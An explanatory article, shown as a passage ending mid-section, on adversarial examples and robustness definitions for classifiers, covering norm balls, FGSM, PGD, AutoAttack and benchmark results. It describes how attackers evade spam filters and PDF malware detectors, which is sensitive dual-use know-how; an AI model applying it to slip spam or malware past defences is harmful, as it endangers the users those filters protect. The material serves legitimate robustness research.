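# Adversarial examples in tabular, image and text data: what counts as a neighbouring input

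## Adversarial examples and the definition of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Usually the attacker starts from an input that the model handles correctly and changes it slightly, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph, changing one figure in a loan application, or replacing one word of a film review with a near-synonym. A model is robust at an input if its answer stays correct under all such changes. Which changes to include is not obvious, and it differs between images, tabular data and text.

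The models in question are classifiers. A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, computes a score for every label in a fixed list, say "panda" and "gibbon", and returns the label with the highest score. In many models the scores sum to one, so people read them as probabilities, or as the model's confidence. A loss function $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is low when the correct label gets a high score. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss on a fixed set of examples. An attacker can instead hold $\theta$ fixed and change $x$ to raise the loss.

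In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made an adversarial example from a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For each pixel value, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. The panda has been the standard illustration ever since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still begins with one.

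### From spam filters to photographs

Spammers were already altering their emails to evade filters by 2004, before the term "adversarial example" was in use. That year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering in *Adversarial Classification* as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In their model, every change to a feature of a message has a cost, and the adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets the message past the filter. If that cost exceeds the value of a delivered message, the adversary leaves the message unchanged. They remark that a spammer will not edit an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

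In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on Hotmail users' mail and measured how many words typical of legitimate email an attacker had to add to spam to get it through. An attacker with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, while one who could send test messages needed 30.

In 2013 two groups made much the same discovery while studying different problems. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, were testing security software. They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, including neural networks, by following the gradient of the detector's score, the direction in which a small change to the input alters the score fastest. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied image networks in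 *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. As Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2017), the group wanted to see what the networks had learned, and expected that changing a network's answer would take a visible change to the object or its background. Almost invisible changes were enough, and one network labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after they were changed in this way. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples", and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast way to make them.

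Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, point out that early spam research could let an attacker alter every character of an email, whereas the later literature, which turned to images, looked for the smallest change that works. The image results were startling because the changes were so small, but a change does not have to be small to make an input adversarial. Biggio and Roli call the belief that it must be small the main misconception about such attacks. They argue that an attacker who is allowed a certain amount of change will use it to get a confidently wrong answer, and has no reason to stop at the first change that barely works.

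### The definition

Let $N(x)$ be the perturbation neighbourhood of $x$: the set of changed inputs that a robustness claim about $x$ covers, together with $x$ itself. Let $y$ be the true label of $x$, meaning the class that a competent person or the facts assign to it, whatever the model answers. Then:

> $f$ is robust at $(x, y)$ over $N(x)$ if $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $N(x)$.

This concerns one input. For a whole model, the matching quantity is the robust error:

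$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq y\}$ equals 1 if the model misclassifies $x'$ and 0 otherwise. The maximum is taken over the whole neighbourhood, so it equals 1 if the model misclassifies any input in $N(x)$. $D$ is the distribution of labelled inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it; in practice, researchers average over a test set. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, but 600 of those 950 have a neighbour that it misclassifies. Its ordinary error is 5%. Its robust error is 65%, and its robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which it classifies the whole neighbourhood correctly, is 35%. If $N(x)$ contains only $x$, robust error equals ordinary error.

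The maximum makes this a strict standard, because one bad neighbour among billions counts as much as a neighbourhood full of them. An average over the neighbourhood would make a network look much more robust. In one experiment, Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Changes found by deliberate search, with an average size of 0.065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made the network misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, made it misclassify only 4.3% of them, so a test with noise alone would have made the network look quite safe.

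Some researchers relax the requirement and call a model robust if the share of bad neighbours stays under some tolerance. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the tolerance is another number that has to be justified. The relaxed definition may well be sensible for accidental noise, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, who can search for bad neighbours even when they are rare.

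### Four choices inside the neighbourhood

The definition has the same form for every kind of data because all the difficulty is in defining the neighbourhood $N(x)$. This requires deciding how to represent the input, which edits to allow, how to measure their size, and which of the edited inputs to accept as valid.

| Choice | Pixel image | Loan application | Film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A grid of brightness values | A row of fields such as income, age and type of job | A sequence of words |
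| Allowed edits | Raise or lower any pixel | Change the savings, but not the date of birth | Replace a word with one from a list of substitutes |
| Size | The largest change to any one pixel | What the changes cost the applicant | The number of words replaced |
| Valid results | Brightness stays in range and people see the same object | The fields fit together and the applicant's true class is the same | The text is readable and gives the same verdict on the film |

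For images, researchers often settle all four decisions at once by taking a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of $x$. The separate decisions are easier to see in the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, who represented each file by how often each of about 100 keywords occurs in it. They allowed only additions, because adding an object to a PDF is easy, while removing one tends to corrupt the file. They measured the size of a change by the total number of added keywords, up to 50. To be valid, a changed file had to keep the working exploit that makes it useful to an attacker, and additions leave the exploit in place. Within that neighbourhood, a linear detector, which adds up weighted keyword counts, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions.

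The right choices also depend on the attacker's goal. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) rank attackers by how freely they can choose the input, from those limited to changes that no human could detect to those who can submit anything. In one example, a person illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that recognises the copyrighted broadcast. The viewers want the stream to get through and will accept heavy cropping as long as they can follow the fight. A neighbourhood limited to tiny pixel changes would exclude such edits. Gilmer and colleagues think that much of the research on defences protects models against attackers who work under restrictions that no real attacker has.

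### Why the true label has to stay put

The formula compares $f(x')$ with $y$, the label of the original input, which makes sense only if every member of $N(x)$ has the same true label as $x$. If an edit turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, a classifier that answers "5" is right, but the formula scores it as wrong. A valid neighbour is a changed input that could occur and that keeps the original's true label. A robustness figure measures robustness only if every input in the neighbourhood is a valid neighbour. Neighbourhoods used in practice can include inputs that are not valid neighbours, even for images.

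The assumption that a small edit preserves the true label is safer for some kinds of data than others. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) contrasts malware with text. A disguised virus is still a virus, so the label holds by construction. With text, researchers try to preserve meaning, for example by allowing only synonyms, but nothing guarantees that this works. Changing one word in a review on the border between praise and complaint may change its true label, and a model that then changes its answer has made no mistake. With loan applications, the true label might be whether the applicant would repay, and an edit such as paying off an old debt could change that.

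Because this assumption so often goes unstated, the literature contains several definitions that look interchangeable. Let $c(x)$ be the true label of $x$. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions in use. Some papers count $x'$ as adversarial when $f(x')$ differs from $f(x)$, the model's answer on the original input; some when it differs from $c(x)$, the original true label, as in the formula above; and some when it differs from $c(x')$, the true label of the changed input. All three agree if the model is right about $x$ and the true label is constant over the neighbourhood. Otherwise they can disagree widely about which inputs are adversarial.

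For example, suppose the inputs are strings of bits, the true label is 1 exactly when the first two bits are both 1, and the classifier has learned this rule perfectly. Flipping the first bit of $x = 1100$ gives $x' = 0100$, and the classifier's answer correctly changes from 1 to 0. Definitions that compare $f(x')$ with $f(x)$ or $c(x)$ still count $x'$ as an adversarial example, even though the classifier made no mistake. Only the definition that compares $f(x')$ with $c(x')$ avoids this, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the general standard.

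Under this definition, they also proved a limit on the robustness of every classifier whose inputs are uniformly random bit strings. For example, if a classifier errs on 1% of 10,000-bit strings, then for half of all inputs, flipping about 117 bits or fewer is enough to produce a string whose correct label differs from the classifier's output. They acknowledge that photographs and emails are nothing like uniformly random strings, so the result does not carry over directly. It does show how a classifier with a low error rate can still have errors close to a great many inputs.

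Most research still uses the original label $y$, largely because the true label of a new input is hard to obtain. Gilmer and colleagues adopt the broadest definition, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. It need not start from an existing input, and if it does, the change can be of any size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write this as $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$, where $\mathcal{O}$ is an oracle that gives the true label of any input, or reports that the input has none. Nobody has such an oracle, so somebody would have to label every candidate in a search that may try thousands. For images and text, this generally means asking people.

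The neighbourhood version avoids this work by using the label already in the test set. Checking a candidate then takes one run of the model and one comparison with $y$, so a computer can check millions of candidates. However, the claim covers only the test inputs and their neighbourhoods, so it doesn't cover a message that a spammer writes from scratch.

### Attacks and certificates

An attack is a search through $N(x)$ for a member that the model gets wrong. How good the search can be depends partly on what the attacker can see of the target model. With white-box access the attacker sees the model's internals, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. With black-box access the attacker can submit inputs and see only the output scores, and with hard-label access only the chosen class. (Usage varies: Biggio and Roli, for instance, use "black-box" for both of these last cases.)

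An attacker with hard-label access, who sees only the filter's verdicts, can still find words that help spam get through. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one legitimate email and one spam email. It turns the legitimate email into the spam one word at a time, submitting each version to the filter, until the verdict changes to spam. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the filter's boundary. The attacker then takes the version that is only just spam and adds dictionary words to it one by one. Any word that changes the verdict back to legitimate is a "good" word that the attacker can use in other messages.

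An attacker can also train a substitute for the target and attack that instead. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on only 100 files, using the target's labels, and attacked it with gradients. The resulting files evaded the target almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it.

One wrong answer on a valid neighbouring input refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed search for such an input is only weak evidence for the claim. Biggio and Roli describe a PDF malware detector that its designers, Šrndić and Laskov, attacked themselves in 2013. The most aggressive strategy they could think of worked on 0.025% of malicious files, and they attributed the low success rate to the detector's nonlinear form. But their strategy was suited to linear classifiers. Gradient attacks designed for nonlinear classifiers soon followed, and Šrndić and Laskov later used one to show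 that detectors of this type were vulnerable.

When Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient of the score alone, neural networks looked far more robust than the other detectors. This was because a network's score can be almost flat over large regions, so the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, many more attacks succeeded against the same networks with the same permitted edits.

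Trying every neighbour would show whether the model is robust at an input, but an image has too many neighbours to try. Mu and Lim put the number for one small image of a digit at more than $10^{200}$. The alternative is a certificate, a proof that no member of the neighbourhood changes the model's answer. Such a proof covers the whole neighbourhood without listing its members. However, a method may fail to find a proof even where the model is robust, which is the opposite of the weakness that attacks have.

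Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. In the earlier example, the model is right on 950 of 1,000 images and its true robust accuracy is 35%. If an attack finds a bad neighbour for 500 of those 950 images, robust accuracy is at most 45%. If a certificate covers 200 of them, it is at least 20%. Neither method settles the remaining 250. The gap is often large for real models, according to Mu and Lim, and models that raise both bounds at once are rare.

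## Pixel images and the norm ball

Image files usually store a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Dividing these values by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, and listing them in a fixed order turns the picture into a vector $x$. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, usually take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so $x$ has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ numbers. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes such as cats and lorries, are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each.

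An attacker's change is a vector $\delta$ of the same length as the picture's vector $x$, and the changed picture is $x' = x + \delta$. Every entry of $\delta$ has the same unit, so a change of 0.01 is about two and a half grey levels in any channel and anywhere in the picture. One can therefore add up changes to different pixels and get a meaningful total, unlike changes in income and age.

### Four ways to measure a change

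Nearly all work on images measures $\delta$ in one of four ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

A picture $x'$ is in the norm ball around $x$ if $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget. (The $\ell_0$ count is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not double it, but the name has stuck.)

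Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, an attacker may alter every channel value, but none by more than $\epsilon$. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most eight grey levels up or down. The result looks like faint grain, and the attacker can't put a black dot on a white wall. An $\ell_0$ limit does allow the dot, because a few values may change by any amount while the rest stay the same.

The $\ell_2$ norm, ordinary Euclidean length, lets the attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little. With a budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker can move a single channel value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 0.009, a little over two grey levels. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the total absolute change. A budget of 4 allows the attacker to change four values from 0 to 1, or 400 values by 0.01.

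Budgets in different norms are not on the same scale. If an attacker changes every channel value of a 224 by 224 RGB image by 4/255, the change has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 4/255, or about 0.016, an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 4/255 \approx 6.1$, an $\ell_1$ length of about 2,361, and an $\ell_0$ count of 150,528. An $\ell_2$ ball just large enough to contain this change also contains images in which only 37 channel values change, each from 0 to 1.

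These norms are conventions and did not come from a study of human vision. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say that no distance measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. They use $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ because most earlier work had used one of them. The budgets are also conventions, but they have a sensible upper limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then be right more than 10% of the time. They mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, so its attack must have been too weak.

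### Why clipping is enough

A pixel value of 252 cannot go up by eight levels, because the scale ends at 255. The attacker therefore clips the values. On a scale from 0 to 1, any value above 1 becomes 1, and any value below 0 becomes 0. Pixels need no other validity rule. Every list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1 is a picture that a screen can show, so each number can be checked on its own. Clipping moves a value back towards the original, so it never takes a picture out of the norm ball.

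As Serban and colleagues describe it, Carlini and Wagner's attack writes each channel value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and searches over $w$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a channel value between 0 and 1, so the search produces only valid images.

Clipping does nothing to preserve the true label. For that, researchers rely on the budget being small, which sometimes fails even at standard budgets.

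Pixel values are also stored as whole numbers. With a budget of 8/255, each channel value can take at most 17 values, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$, storable neighbours. Most attacks treat pixel values as real numbers and leave rounding until afterwards, which can undo a finely tuned change. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues for measuring distances between the whole-number images. Rounding matters little with a budget of eight levels, but more when the budget is close to one level.

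### One gradient step

Because the values are almost continuous, an attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. It holds one number $g_i$ for each channel value, which tells how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For small changes,

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ without regard to the others. To make the sum as large as possible, the attacker raises a value by the full $\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda:

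$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)), \quad \text{followed by clipping.}$$

If three channels have grey levels 120, 60 and 252 and gradients +0.9, −0.01 and +0.3, FGSM with a budget of eight levels moves them to 128, 52 and 260. Clipping then reduces the last value to 255. The second value moves as far as the first, although its gradient is ninety times smaller, because an $\ell_\infty$ budget limits each channel separately, so changing one leaves no less for the others.

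Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the method's success to the number of channels. Each change is tiny, but all of them push the loss in the same direction, so the total effect grows with the number of channels while the largest single change stays fixed. For a linear model the approximation is exact, and the single step finds the worst case. Neural networks are not linear, but a budget of 0.25 still made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

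*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for convolutional networks with random weights, one gradient step on the input usually changes the answer. The $\ell_2$ length of the step stays bounded as the image grows, so the average change per pixel shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. It covers only untrained networks, so it doesn't show how much training might help.

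### Many steps and a projection

FGSM judges the whole ball by the slope at its centre. If the loss curves, the point it jumps to may be far from the worst. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the search for an $\ell_\infty$ ball runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around $x$.
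2. Compute the gradient at the current picture and move every channel value by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the ball: set any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original to the nearest permitted value, then clip to the range 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If the model still answers correctly, try another random start.

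Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. For a channel value that began at level 120, a budget of eight allows 112 to 128. If the value stands at 127 and the next step would take it to 129, projection returns it to 128.

Other norms need other projections. For $\ell_2$, the attacker multiplies $\delta$ by $\epsilon / \|\delta\|_2$ whenever its norm exceeds $\epsilon$. For $\ell_1$, the attacker subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero, which tends to leave a few large changes. All these projections take little compute, which is a large part of why norm balls are convenient.

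For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight levels and seven steps of two levels each. The steps add up to 14 levels, so the search can reach the edge of the ball and still change direction. They also trained a network on pictures attacked in this way, a method called adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of unchanged pictures correctly. Within the same ball, increasingly strong searches lowered its accuracy to 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty.

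To test whether an even better search would find many more errors, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual pictures. The runs ended at many different places in the ball, but with similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. This has held up well for their own networks, but it was not safe to assume for the defences that other people proposed in the following years, some of which had gradients that were little use for finding errors.

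### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated robustness claims to the way researchers ran PGD. The step size is fixed, and a poor choice can leave the search stuck. The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also cause PGD to fail. It is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the correct label. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but it brings $p_y$ so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

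Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. On CIFAR-10, a network using a defence by Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.30% of unchanged images correctly. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, an attack with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, whereas Croce and Hein's full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

Their remedy has two parts. Auto-PGD starts with steps as long as $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and goes back to the best picture so far. The other part is a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

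$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, but it leaves this fraction unchanged because it scales the numerator and denominator equally.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, and two older attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without tuning. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported,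 by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8.

AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it needs no tuning. Its fixed settings prevent researchers from tuning the attack badly when they test their own defences, and make results comparable across papers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to the fixed settings, the automatic checks and the variety of attacks. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack for every entry.

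Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimal test, and its figures are upper estimates of robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no errors beyond those the model already made on unchanged pictures, but Square Attack helped lower the figure to 18.50%, and more restarts later lowered it to 7.40%. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko, Sehwag and colleagues (2021) therefore invite attacks designed for a particular defence, and the leaderboard lists the lowest known figure next to AutoAttack's.

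### How robust image classifiers are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the results of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged images. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The last column compares each model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset, norm and budget | Models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Average change in clean accuracy |
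|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

The best models do much better than these averages. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the top entry on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. On the same test, the network that Mądry and colleagues released has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and an ordinarily trained network has zero. On CIFAR-100, with the same norm and budget, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%. The top CIFAR-10 models date from 2024, and much of the progress came from scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) attributes earlier records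 on CIFAR-10 to 50 million additional images, and strong results on ImageNet to larger networks.

The ranking of models depends on the attack used to test them. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust network on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. MeanSparse contains an added operation that interferes with gradients. When evaluators replaced this operation with a smooth approximation while computing the gradient, accuracy fell to 73.10%, which puts the network in second place.

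*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares robust networks with human judgements. For ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and again under AutoAttack, it reports robust accuracy of 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L and 62.3% for Swin-L. Seventeen other networks, taken from RobustBench, range from 38.8% to 61.4%. All these figures come from the same sample of 1,000 images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and small differences in rank mean little.

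Swin-L has a clean accuracy of 79.7%, so AutoAttack found a misclassified neighbour for about 22% of the pictures that the model had classified correctly. For the top CIFAR-10 model, the share is 21%. Both are large improvements on 100%, but they are still high for changes that are hard to see.

A robust accuracy also applies only to the neighbourhood in which it was measured. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and each model did worse than random guessing when scored by its worst result over all the attacks.

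### Two ways to spend one budget

A single norm ball contains changes that look quite different from each other. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) examines this for the $\ell_1$ norm, with a budget of 20 on ImageNet. An attacker can use up this budget by changing 20 channel values from 0 to 1, which leaves bright specks, or by changing 1,275 values by four grey levels each, which leaves faint grain.

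Attacks on the $\ell_1$ ball tend to produce the specks. To test whether they must, Shirian and colleagues kept the total budget and capped the change to any single value. They ran three $\ell_1$ attacks with tighter and tighter caps on ordinarily trained models, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. In every combination, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. At the tightest cap that did so, the largest single change was typically 80% smaller, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled.

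A cap of four grey levels lowered the share of pictures on which an $\ell_1$ version of Auto-PGD succeeded from 89.03% to 84.99% for one ImageNet network, ResNet-50. So specks mostly result from how the attack searches, at least against ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks gave more mixed results.

The attacks had to stay within the cap at every step, because clipping a finished change to the cap leaves part of the budget unused when the search could have applied it elsewhere. In some tests, clipping afterwards lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points. On the network ViT-B/16, Auto-PGD succeeded more often with a cap of four levels (67.25%) than without one (63.50%). Every capped change is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search had missed some successful changes.

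### Neighbourhoods that are not norm balls

Moving a camera slightly to the left hardly changes the picture to a viewer, but a pixel at the edge of a black line on white paper may go from 0 to 1. That is the largest possible distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Norm balls of the usual size leave out many harmless changes like this one, so researchers have built other neighbourhoods to include them.

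**Rotation and translation.** Let $T_{\varphi,u,v}(x)$ be the picture $x$ after turning it by an angle $\varphi$ and shifting it by $u$ pixels across and $v$ pixels down. The neighbourhood is

$$N(x) = \{T_{\varphi,u,v}(x) : |\varphi| \le \varphi_{\max},\ |u| \le s,\ |v| \le s\}.$$

A neighbourhood made of rotations and shifts has only three parameters (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), compared with thousands for a norm ball. If the angle is a whole number of degrees up to 10 in either direction, and each shift is a whole number of pixels up to 3 in either direction, there are $21 \times 7 \times 7 = 1{,}029$ neighbours, few enough for a computer to try them all. The definition must also specify how to fill the corners that a rotation leaves empty. Although this neighbourhood is small, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel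 and colleagues, 2025) lists rotations and shifts among the natural changes that earlier work found effective against leading models.

**One recolouring for all pixels.** Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker choose a single function $f$ from colours to colours and apply it to every pixel:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \to (f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

Here each $x_i$ is the colour of a whole pixel. Two pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour, so the attacker can't add grain, and outlines and shading largely survive. But each colour may change much more than a norm ball would allow. Laidlaw and Feizi limit how far $f$ may move a colour along each of three colour axes. They also want similar colours to change in similar ways. For example, if green gets lighter, yellow-green should too. Their attack enforces the first limit strictly, but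 the second was hard to enforce directly, so the attack only penalises violations, and the boundary of the neighbourhood is not quite exact.

Recolouring alone cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%. Combined with other attacks, it cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 3.6%. Laidlaw and Feizi also prove that combining a norm ball with a change of brightness gives neighbours that neither allows alone. For example, suppose two grey pixels are both at 0.8, the norm budget is 0.03, and the picture can be brightened by up to 10%. Brightening takes both pixels to 0.88, and the norm budget can then take one to 0.91 and the other to 0.85. The norm ball alone could not reach 0.91, and brightening alone would keep the two pixels equal.

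**Distance in a learned perceptual measure.** LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two pictures by what a fixed neural network computes from them:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat\phi_l(x)_{hw} - \hat\phi_l(x')_{hw}\right) \right\|_2^2$$

At each position $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, which has height $H_l$ and width $W_l$, the network produces a vector of activations. We write $\hat\phi_l$ for this vector scaled to unit length, and the weights $w_l$ are trained on people's judgements of which pictures look alike. The neighbourhood is the set of pictures with channel values between 0 and 1 and $d(x,x') \le \epsilon$. It can include pictures altered by a slight blur, a small shift or a change of lighting, even when many pixel values change by a large amount. It can exclude pictures with grain added to a smooth sky, even when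 the grain fits within an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

The formula for a learned distance such as LPIPS doesn't show which pictures fall inside the ball, and there is no simple way to project a picture onto it. Since the measure is a neural network, an attacker may also find pictures that it scores as close but people see as different. Shirian and colleagues used LPIPS to compare their specks and grain on ImageNet, and the capped changes scored as closer to the original. They take this only as evidence of lower measured distortion and make no claim about what people notice.

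Some researchers set no limit on the size of the change and instead check with people that the label still holds. Zimmerli and colleagues laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs and asked six people to sort them into ten classes. The participants stayed above 93% accuracy even with the most opaque patterns, while several of the models tested did much worse, starting with the faintest patterns. Across 36 models and six families of changes, including paintings and weather effects, the best model, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3%. This figure is not comparable with the 22% for Swin-L, because these tests apply changes chosen in advance, while AutoAttack searches for the worst picture for each model.

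## When pixel distance and meaning disagree

AutoAttack counts an answer as correct if it matches the label of the original picture, which takes for granted that no change within the budget turns the picture into something else. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this a subtle assumption behind the usual definition of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues argue that norm balls violate it, and that no choice of budget puts this right. Their argument has four steps:

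1. A robustness test over a norm ball gives every picture in the ball the label of the original.
2. Pixel distance does not follow the true label. For some pictures, a change that alters the class is smaller than another change that leaves the class alone.
3. For such a picture, every budget either leaves out harmless changes or lets in changes that alter the class.
4. A model that gives the same answer throughout the ball may therefore still fail on harmless changes outside it, or else must fail on altered pictures inside it.

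### Two opposite mistakes

Take a picture $x$ that the model $f$ classifies correctly, and let $\mathcal{O}$ again be the oracle that gives the true label of any input, or $\bot$ if the input has none. A sensitivity-based adversarial example is a picture $x^*$ within the budget for which the model's answer changes although the true label does not:

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x).$$

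This is the usual kind, such as the panda. In practice researchers check only the first condition and assume the second, though *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) makes both part of its definition. For an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes and the model's answer does not:

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot.$$

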